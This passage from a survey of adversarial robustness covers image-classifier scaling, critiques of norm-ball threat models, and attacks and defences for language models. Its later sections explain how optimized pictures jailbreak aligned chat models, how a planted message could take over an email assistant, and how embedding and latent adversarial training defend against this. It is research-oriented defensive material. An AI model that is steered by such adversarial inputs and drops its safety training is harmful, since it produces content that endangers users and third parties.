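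These long-range predictions are much less certain than the fit, because they extend it by about nine orders of magnitude and assume a perfect generator, which nobody has. The formula also includes a constant term, so it was bound to predict some kind of plateau. Bartoldson's group fitted two other formulas too. For one good generator and a budget of $10^{25}$ operations, the three formulas predicted losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which correspond to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The highest accuracy came from the only formula without a constant term.

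The law was more useful for planning. Under it, model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and the networks of 2023 were too large for their compute budgets. Bartoldson's group trained a network with 79 million weights on more images, using the same compute as Wang's network with 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 70.7% for Wang's. Another of the group's networks, trained on 300 million generated images used once each and no real ones, reached 71.7%.

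By their count, one weight update with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss takes about as much arithmetic as 27 forward passes, compared with 3 for an ordinary update. This ninefold increase is a little below the elevenfold increase expected from counting pairs of forward and backward passes, because an attack step requires the gradient for the pixels but not for the weights.

### What compute buys without more data

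A year earlier, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different sizes, losses, numbers of attack steps and lengths of training. They then took the most robust network at each level of compute, $C$, and fitted a curve:

$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)} = 50.86 \times C^{0.01} .$$

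Ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, for example from 60% to 61.4%. On this trend, going from 60% to 71% would take about 20 million times as much compute.

Peng's network had already reached 71% without anything close to that increase. The networks in Debenedetti's study trained for up to 400 passes and used at most a million generated images, whereas Wang's 2023 network trained for the equivalent of 2,000 passes on 50 million. The curve therefore describes how robustness changes with compute when the number of images hardly grows. Debenedetti and colleagues found that robustness rose faster with compute in the runs that used generated images, and that whether a run used them was among the best predictors of its robust accuracy, along with the loss and the number of weights.

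Gowal's group had reported 63.58% for a network trained on a million generated images. Debenedetti's group tried to reproduce this result by rebuilding the training procedure from the paper and published code. They checked it carefully and got 59.92%. The 3.7-point gap is larger than several of the advances in the CIFAR-10 table, so small gains between research groups may come partly from unreported training details.

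### ImageNet at 4/255

On ImageNet, the early gains came from new network designs and longer training. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 38.6% AutoAttack accuracy for a mid-sized Swin transformer after only ten passes through the data. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 47.6% with the XCiT transformer. Robust training lowered the clean accuracy of three XCiT networks by about 8 to 9 points compared with ordinary training.

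Convolutional networks caught up with transformers once researchers modernized them. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows much of its layout from transformers. Both kinds of network normally start by cutting the image into square patches and processing each patch in a single step. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that replacing this first layer with a short stack of ordinary convolutions made both more robust. By the end of 2023, a large Swin transformer had reached 59.6% and a large ConvNeXt 59.4%, so neither design had a clear advantage.

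Older designs are much less robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports accuracy under AutoAttack of 42.2% for a ResNet-101 and 62.3% for a large Swin transformer on the same 1,000 images. The transformer has more than four times as many weights and was trained for longer, so only part of the difference is due to its design.

The largest jump came from data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers on up to 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Most of these images have no class label, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption, which a separate, fixed network encoded. To save compute, they trained mostly on shrunken images with one or two attack steps, then briefly on full-sized images with three. In a test on ImageNet alone, shrinking the images cut computation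 by 75% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points.

The table gives their results under 20-step PGD. The huge model has about twice as many weights as the large one.

| Transformer | Training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.3 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | 1.3 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | 13 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
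| Large | 400 million | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The huge model was only 0.2 points more robust than the large one with 1.3 million images but 2.2 points more robust with 13 million, so a larger model helped robustness mainly when there was more data. The runs on larger datasets also lasted longer, but when Wang and colleagues increased the large model's training set from 1.3 million to 13 million images without training it for longer, its robust accuracy still rose by 1.4 points.

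Their biggest network, with a billion weights, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack. It took about 12 times as much compute as the large Swin transformer, and its robust accuracy was 11.4 points higher. Its robust accuracy is also well above the best ImageNet result in *VanillaBench*, 62.12%. They saw no sign of a plateau like the one predicted for CIFAR-10, but their experiments covered a much smaller range than Bartoldson's extrapolation.

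### The remaining cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* matched robust models with ordinary networks of a similar design. It also compared all 186 robust models with the best and the median ordinary model for each dataset. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar design | Same design only |
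|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy a company would lose by deploying the robust one. It is a poorer measure of the effect of robust training, because the best ordinary models also have newer designs and have often trained on far more data. CoCa, the top ImageNet model at 91.0%, trained on billions of outside images. It also tops the list that is supposed to exclude models trained on extra data, so that filter is unreliable.

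The median has a different weakness, since it depends on which models are on the list. The ImageNet list ranges from 38.1% to 91.0% accuracy and includes models that learned from only one or a few examples per class. This is why the average accuracy loss on ImageNet is almost twice as large when measured from the best model as when measured from the median.

Comparing each robust model with an ordinary model of the same design comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training, but about half of the matches are approximate, and at least one looks wrong. *VanillaBench* puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.1% clean accuracy, 20.2 points below its ordinary counterpart. The counterpart's accuracy would then be 95.34%, which is exactly the figure *VanillaBench* uses for a similar network on CIFAR-10. A comparable network reaches only about 81% on CIFAR-100. The average loss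 of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably too high. The 14.0-point average from exact matches is the better estimate, though it is based on only ten models. On CIFAR-10, using only exact matches makes the average loss slightly larger.

Even an exact match can understate the loss of accuracy, because many recent robust models were trained on millions of extra images and the ordinary models were not. The comparison is fairest when both are trained on the same images. Raghunathan's group did this on CIFAR-10 and found a loss of 4.6 points.

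The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk as robust models have improved. The average clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 87.1% for those published in 2018 to 91.4% for those of 2024, and on ImageNet from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. The two strongest transformers, neither of which is in *VanillaBench*, come closer still to ordinary models. Wu's CIFAR-10 network is 3.7 points below the best ordinary model, compared with a smallest gap of 4.3 in *VanillaBench* at the same budget. On ImageNet, the billion-weight network is 7.1 points below the best ordinary model, compared with 9.5 for the closest model in *VanillaBench*.

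## 2018 to 2026: whether the epsilon ball is the right test

The gains in robust accuracy since 2017 are against attacks inside a small norm ball. Critics object that real attackers don't limit themselves to the ball, that robustness inside it carries over poorly to other kinds of change, and that the original label is no longer correct for some images inside it. Researchers also disagree about whether robust networks classify images more as people do.

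### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes imperceptible, and found no convincing example. Most attackers have more freedom. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture. A spammer only has to deliver the advertisement and can design the message from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

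Papers on defences often cite an altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method works from every angle and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows signs over.

A small norm is also a poor measure of whether people will notice a change. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes many pixel values by large amounts, so the result usually lies far outside the ball.

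Gilmer and colleagues showed how little the epsilon ball covers by attacking the MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained with PGD. They changed the background freely but left each digit and the pixels next to it alone. The digits remained readable, yet the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which needed no knowledge of the network, drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It took a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

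The simplest attack is to submit unmodified images until the network gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training makes this attack easier because it lowers clean accuracy. At the clean accuracies reported in 2017, an attacker would need about eight images on average to find a mistake by Mądry's adversarially trained wide CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 21 for the normally trained version.

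Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, disagreed with this part of it. He argued that the number of errors usually matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find, repeat and transfer them. In his view, developers should weigh clean and robust accuracy by how often they expect attacks. If a fraction $q$ of the images come from an attacker who uses 20-step PGD, the wide robust network is the better choice when

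$$87.3\,(1-q) + 45.8\,q > 95.2\,(1-q) + 3.5\,q ,$$

which means when $q$ is above about 16%. Few systems face attacks that often, though a single successful attack may also do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for gradient attacks outside the laboratory. They found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the others that the researchers examined used tricks that had been known for decades.

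Human expertise also mattered more than computation in a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the claim in their title, because an incident database contains only attacks that someone noticed and reported, and subtle attacks are easy to miss.

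Few attackers have the access that a white-box attack requires. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% said outsiders could both see their model and submit inputs to it. The share rose to 34.6% when outsiders did not need to see the model. Black-box research also often assumed the wrong conditions. Most of the attacks the paper compared needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. Usually outsiders could make no queries, fewer than 100, or as many as they liked.

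In other domains, attackers face constraints that a norm does not describe. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that the features used to detect network intrusions depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one separately, as they could with pixels. Published demonstrations also do not establish how common real attacks are. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases and found that some came from academics with no malicious aim, so it remains unclear who would carry out such an attack.

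### The ball as a minimum requirement

Defenders of the norm ball mostly accept these facts, but reply that a trustworthy model should pass this test even if passing is not enough. In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) call it a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical. They reason that a change that means nothing to a person should not affect the model's answer, and that a model whose answer does change must be relying on something irrelevant.

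They also doubt that anyone could write a better rule that allows proofs, because visual similarity has no formal definition. A second neural network could test whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

Methods developed for the ball can also be useful outside it. A rotated photograph is usually far from the original in pixel space, but the angle of rotation is a single number. Researchers can limit the angle to, say, 10 degrees in either direction and search that range for an angle that changes the model's answer, or prove that none does. Mangal and colleagues cite several certification methods that work this way.

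*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) calls norm-bounded robustness a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. Failure on such a simple problem suggests that harder ones are out of reach too. This is a good argument for the ball as a scientific test, but a weaker guide to protecting a particular product. A company whose attackers never see the model and can make large changes to inputs may gain little from adversarial training, yet it still loses clean accuracy.

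White-box attacks are more realistic where developers publish a model's weights, as they do for some language models that accept images. The 4.1% in the industry survey also includes only access that companies allow. An attacker without that access may be able to steal the weights or transfer an attack from a substitute model.

### Other norms and rotations

Goodfellow's group proposed small-norm attacks in 2014 as an easily measured problem whose solution might carry over to other problems. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences worked essentially by training on the measure itself, and they did not seem to carry over. Mądry's MNIST network, for example, was vulnerable to small perturbations in other norms.

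Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that defending a network against one type of perturbation can make it more vulnerable to another. They proved that some conflict between types is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. Tsipras and colleagues' 2018 model can illustrate why. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features each lean slightly towards $y$, with a mean of $0.03y$.

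Consider two attackers:

- An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the lean of every weak feature but cannot change the sign of $x_1$.
- An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn $x_1$ from 1 into −1. If the attacker spread the same budget over the weak features, their average would move by only 0.0002.

A classifier that uses only $x_1$ withstands the first attacker but fails completely against the second, and one that averages the weak features has the opposite problem. No combination of the features avoids this, because the two attackers can produce inputs that look the same. When the L-infinity attacker alters an input from class 1, the result usually has $x_1 = 1$ and weak features that lean towards −1. The L1 attacker produces the same pattern from class −1. Whichever answer the classifier gives for this pattern, one of the attackers succeeds, so its accuracy against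 the more damaging of the two cannot be much better than the 50% that guessing would achieve.

The conflict also appeared on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together, and robust accuracy reached only 50%. Gradient masking partly caused this result, so the low accuracy reflects the difficulty of training against several attacks as well as any real conflict between them. Tramèr and Boneh found similar trade-offs on CIFAR-10. Attacks that blended two types of perturbation lowered accuracy further.

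MultiRobustBench, a benchmark from 2023, covers a wider range of attacks. Talluri reports that Dai and colleagues used it to test 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 settings per model. When the attacker could choose the worst setting, the models did worse than random guessing. This can happen because a random guess is sometimes right, while the attacker needs only one setting that works. The result depends heavily on the maximum attack strength, since any model fails if the change to the input is large enough. It is good evidence that the models lack general robustness, but it does not show how they would do against a typical unforeseen attack.

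### Training on several kinds of attack

The obvious remedy is to train on more than one kind of attack. For each image, the developer can run every attack and train on the one that causes the highest loss, or train on all of them and average the losses. Each added attack increases the computation for both options. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* instead combines the norms inside a single PGD run. At each step, the attack computes the steepest move under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

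Picking one attack at random for each image takes less computation. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) does this with the TRADES loss, choosing among an L-infinity perturbation, a rotation combined with a shift, and all of these changes together. The random choice is meant to keep the network from specializing in one kind of attack. Testing against rotations and shifts needs no gradient, because only three numbers vary (the angle and the two distances) and a computer can try a grid of values.

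These methods still require the developer to list the attacks in advance. Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggested reserving some kinds of change for testing. A network that does well on these has at least learned something that carries over to changes it did not train on.

### Images whose true label has changed

An image's true class may also change inside the ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter the true class while the network, being too invariant, keeps its original answer. Standard adversarial examples instead exploit a network's excessive sensitivity, changing its answer but not the true class.

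Researchers found changes to MNIST digits, within the epsilon ball, that made people see a different digit. Leading robust networks, including one with a proof of robustness, still gave the old answer. The proof correctly guaranteed the same answer throughout the ball, but that answer was wrong for some of the images in it. The usual test gives a changed image the original's label, so it counts this mistake as a success.

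Training for robustness at a large radius can therefore make a network worse at detecting real changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues traced the problem to features that predict the label in a dataset but are more robust than the class itself. Suppose every boat in a collection of photographs is on open water and no other object is. A classifier that checks only for water would be accurate and very robust on this collection, but it would still label a photograph "boat" after someone had erased the boat.

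This is compatible with the large distances that Yang and colleagues measured between images of different classes. They compared images within each dataset, and an altered digit need not resemble any image in the dataset. A ball of radius 0.3 around an MNIST image can therefore contain an image that a person would label differently, even though it may never overlap a ball around an MNIST image of another class.

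### A human study of attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues checked how often this happens on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, each sorted the attacked versions into the ten classes and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people then sorted the unaltered versions.

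An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In some, the raters could not make out any clear object. In about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a recognizable picture of another class.

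On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. To estimate human accuracy on the full test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 images right, since the network had. This gives 90.46%, close to the plateau their scaling law predicts.

The assumption makes the estimate too high if people would misread some of those 7,371 images. But the attack did not cause every human error. The raters' accuracy on the attacked images was about 25% lower than on the clean versions, so they must have misclassified roughly 300 to 400 of the clean images too. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are hard to recognize even unaltered. The attack therefore explains only about six of the 9.5 points between the estimate and perfect accuracy.

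Three raters from one research team are also too few to represent people in general, and they knew the purpose of the study. A different rule for validity would have given a different count. The study is reasonable evidence that some attacked images have lost their original label, but 90.46% is only a rough estimate of what people could achieve.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test. Their network's robust accuracy would then rise from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. This correction favours the network, because the raters looked only at images it had got wrong. Some of the images it got right may have been invalid too, and removing those would lower its score. The invalid images also came from attacks on this network, so they might not be the right ones to remove when testing another.

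### Evidence that robust networks are closer to human vision

The images that misled both the network and most of the raters suggest that robust networks share some features with human vision. Tsipras and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2018. When displayed as an image, the input gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise, while that of an adversarially trained network follows edges and other visible shapes. A large perturbation that follows this gradient often makes the image look like the wrong class, so a dog may start to look like a cat.

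Experiments with people support this. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that small L2 perturbations of high-resolution photographs could mislead people, and that perturbations made on robust networks did so more easily. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues had fooled people with attacks on ordinary networks, but only when viewers had little time to look.

In 2020, Golan and colleagues showed people images on which two models disagreed. When only one model was adversarially trained, people tended to agree with that one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites these results and several monkey experiments in which images optimized on robust networks influenced activity in the visual cortex.

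Such results show that robust networks and people respond to some of the same features, but not that they draw the boundaries between classes in the same places. When Golan and colleagues generated images to make two robust models disagree, the images were often unrecognizable, so it was hard to tell which model was closer to human judgment.

### Images designed to split robust networks

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues addressed this problem in the 2026 study by using an image generator to keep the pictures recognizable. They took four ImageNet networks trained at 4/255: a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt and two transformers. For each pair of networks, they chose two different classes, such as lion and race car, and searched for a generator input that produced an image the first network would confidently classify as a lion and the second as a race car. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking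 could not affect it.

With $p_1(A)$ for the first network's probability of class $A$ and $p_2(B)$ for the second network's probability of class $B$, the search minimized

$$-\ln p_1(A) - \ln p_2(B) .$$

This is low only if both networks are confident in their different answers. Eight classes give 56 ordered pairs for each of the six pairs of networks, and keeping three images for each combination gave 1,008 images. Sixty people each viewed 168 images and chose between the two classes, so every image had ten human judgments.

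| What predicted a person's choice | Images | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The four networks | Made to split that network from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four networks | Made to split two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | All | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other person | All | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | All | 85.9% |

On the images in the first row, the majority choice among the other people matched a person's own choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better than a coin toss, even on images where all ten people agreed.

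All four scores are close to 50% largely because of how the images were selected. Reznik and colleagues kept an image only if its two networks preferred opposite classes. Whichever class a person chose, only one of the two networks matched that choice, so the average score of the four networks had to be about 50%.

But one network could have done much better than the others. If its class boundaries had matched people's, it would have agreed with people in most of its disagreements with the other networks and scored about 87%, while the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed with simulations that such a network would have scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. In the actual results, none of the four stood out. A more detailed comparison that also took confidence into account found that the two convolutional networks weakly matched human judgments.

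The 17 other networks are a fairer test of how often networks in general agree with people, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or select the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, which is well above chance but 14 percentage points below the agreement between two people. More robust networks did not agree with people noticeably more often than less robust ones.

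Even 67.3% probably understates how well these networks match people on ordinary photographs. Two strong robust networks disagreed on every image in the study, and other networks with similar designs and training are likely to find such images difficult too. The study also didn't compare robust networks with ordinarily trained ones, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brought them closer to human judgment than ordinary training would have.

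The findings are consistent with the earlier evidence for shared features. Adversarial training does not directly constrain how a network classifies images outside the epsilon balls around its training photographs. The generated images were not restricted to those balls, so a network could classify them differently from people even if it fully met its robustness target.

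## 2016 to 2026: perturbing the images and embeddings given to language models

PGD changes its input by tiny amounts, which is impossible with text, so researchers who use it on language models perturb something continuous instead. If a model accepts images as well as text, they can apply the original attack directly to the images. For text alone, they perturb the vectors that the model computes from the words.

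### From tokens to vectors

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives only 100,000 points in a space that may have thousands of dimensions. Backpropagation gives the gradient with respect to an embedding as easily as with respect to a pixel, but a small step along that gradient lands on a point that matches no token. Rounding to the nearest token usually restores the original.

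An attacker who can only type has no use for these in-between points, but a developer can train on them. If $E(x)$ is the list of embeddings for a text $x$, the min-max objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, E(x) + \delta, y) \Big] ,$$

where the loss is now a function of the embeddings. The perturbation can also enter deeper in the network. If $f$ stands for the first few layers and $g$ for the rest, the model computes $g(f(x) + \delta)$, and $\delta$ changes the hidden activations.

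An epsilon of 8/255 always means eight brightness levels for a pixel, but embeddings have no natural scale. In a simple network, doubling every embedding and halving the weights that multiply them leaves the outputs unchanged but halves the effect of a perturbation of fixed size. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, pointed out that a network could therefore make the perturbations insignificant by learning very long embeddings. They prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to mean zero and variance one. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead set epsilon relative to the average length of the model's embeddings. For Llama 2 and Mistral, two open chat models, they used 0.05, so each token's vector could move by up to 5% of the average length.

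### Early use on text classifiers

Miyato and colleagues wanted their method to reduce overfitting. They did not intend it as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. On a set of film reviews, a version called virtual adversarial training cut their network's error in telling positive from negative reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. It penalizes any change the perturbation causes in the network's output, much as TRADES later did, so it could also learn from reviews without labels. Random noise of the same size helped less.

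*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) takes several PGD steps, averages the weight gradients from all of them, and then updates the weights once, whereas free adversarial training updates the weights after every step. FreeLB raised the score of BERT-base, a widely used language model, from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. It raised the score of the larger RoBERTa model from 88.5 to 88.8.

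Adversarial training thus improved ordinary accuracy on text while it was lowering accuracy on images. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. RoBERTa gained about 3.6 points on a grammar task with 8,500 training examples but only 0.4 on a task with 393,000. The two tasks use different metrics, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the earlier finding that training on attacked images acts as a regularizer and helps mainly when data are scarce.

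### Pictures that undo safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an input that gets around this training is called a jailbreak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tried existing text attacks, which could change up to 30 tokens. The better of two attacks made GPT-2, an older model without safety training, produce toxic words in up to 84% of trials, but it succeeded in at most 8% against Vicuna, a chat model with safety training.

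This did not show that Vicuna was robust, because Carlini and colleagues found that text attacks also failed in cases where they had made sure that a successful input existed. They predicted that better text attacks would succeed. Later that year Zou and colleagues published one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then tests them.

Pictures needed no new attack. A model that accepts them has an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into vectors, which the language model then processes like token embeddings. Every step from pixel to output is differentiable, so the attacker can run PGD on the picture to make chosen harmful text more likely:

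$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x + \delta) .$$

Here $x$ is the picture and the $y_i$ are examples of harmful text. Carlini's group found that such pictures could easily make open models produce harmful text.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, optimized a picture on a small set of hateful sentences, with a budget of 16/255. When they showed a model this picture together with other harmful requests, it often complied, even with kinds of request unrelated to those sentences. This happened with three open models, and pictures made on one also worked to some extent on the others. A comparable search over text took about 12 times as much computation.

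A person who wants to jailbreak a chat model has no reason to keep the picture looking normal, and Qi and colleagues also ran the attack without a limit on the pixels. A tight limit on the perturbation matters more when the attacker is someone other than the user. For example, a stranger could send a message designed to take control of an assistant that reads the user's email, and may need the picture in it to look normal to the user. This case is closer to the norm-ball threat model than most real attacks on image classifiers are.

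Newer open models remain vulnerable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to make LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision answer questions about pictures wrongly. Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy, which Fox and colleagues take as evidence that robustness does not follow from ordinary accuracy. However, it was also less accurate before the attack, so it had less accuracy to lose.

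### Robust image encoders

One defence is to train only the image encoder adversarially and leave the language model alone. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues did this without labels. Their method keeps the new encoder's output for an attacked picture close to the original encoder's output for the clean one:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \| \phi(x + \delta) - \phi_0(x) \|_2^2 \Big] ,$$

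where $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one. Because the outputs for clean pictures also stay close to the originals, the language model can use the new encoder without retraining.

Such encoders have faced less demanding tests than image classifiers have. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used jailbreak images made on substitute models, with budgets of 16/255 and 128/255. An attacker who knew the new encoder's weights could target it directly and would probably do better. The 128/255 budget is also too large for a worst-case test, because it lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. Another attack in the paper combined pixel perturbations with written words and generated imagery, which a small norm ball does not cover.

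### Continuous adversarial training

The first successful adversarial training of chat models used text attacks. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, which runs GCG during training and teaches the model to refuse the resulting prompts. Xhonneux's group replaced GCG with PGD on the embeddings and called the method continuous adversarial training (CAT).

Each harmful request $x$ in the training set comes with a harmful reply $h$ and a refusal $s$. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely, with a separate limit for each token:

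$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every token } i} \; \ln p_\theta(h \mid E(x) + \delta) .$$

With the perturbation fixed, training then minimizes

$$-\ln p_\theta(s \mid E(x) + \delta^*) \; + \; \ln p_\theta(h \mid E(x) + \delta^*) \; - \; \ln p_\theta(y' \mid E(x')) .$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third uses ordinary requests $x'$ with good answers $y'$, because a model trained only on the first two terms could learn to refuse everything.

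The second term has no lower limit, since the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. In early experiments it dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a threshold beyond which further reductions hardly count. They also tested a second method, CAPO, which compares the trained model $p_\theta$ with the original model $p_0$ and aims for a fixed gap:

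$$\left( \ln \frac{p_\theta(s \mid E(x) + \delta^*)}{p_0(s \mid E(x))} - \ln \frac{p_\theta(h \mid E(x) + \delta^*)}{p_0(h \mid E(x))} - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2 .$$

With $\beta = 0.25$ the target gap is 2, and the loss rises again if the gap exceeds 2. CAPO needs no ordinary conversations in its training data.

The next table shows some of their results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request. Each of the last three columns is based on only 40 requests, so one request changes the score by 2.5 points.

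| Model and training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 69.4% | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 67.3% | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 67.2% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 54.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 50.7% | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 61.7% | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |

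CAT protected both models well against GCG, which adds a string of tokens to the request, but did little against PAIR's rewordings. When Xhonneux's group ran the same kind of fine-tuning without the perturbations, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, so the gain depended on them. An embedding attack with no size limit still broke every model, as expected if training has not masked the gradient.

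Computing one attack took 20 forward and backward passes with CAT and 2,570 with R2D2. Over all of training, R2D2 used about 700 times as many passes as CAT and 300 times as many as CAPO. The difference in GPU time is much smaller, about tenfold. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) lists 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT on models of the same size. One likely reason is that a GPU can test many of GCG's candidate prompts at once, while PGD steps have to run one after another.

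### Latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, perturbed the hidden activations instead, though they did not expect a real attacker to have access to them. They reasoned that deeper layers represent concepts more compactly, so a failure that is hard to trigger with any known input may be easier to trigger there. A developer could then train against failures that nobody has found yet.

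The attack was untargeted, meaning that it only raised the loss on the correct output. On ImageNet, the researchers tested networks against 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Latent training gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than training on perturbed pixels. In most runs, pixel training left the network more vulnerable to the new attacks than it had been before. The advantage of latent training was much smaller for a text classifier. In some experiments with a chat model, both embedding and latent training strengthened a harmful behaviour that the researchers had trained the model to produce in response to a secret trigger.

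In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted attack that pushes the model towards a specific harmful reply. They perturbed four layers spread through the network, each with its own L2 limit, and only at the prompt's token positions. They added this attack to CAT-style training and tested the combination on Llama 3 8B, an open chat model with 8 billion weights.

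| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | PAIR success | GCG success | Success when the attacker writes the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
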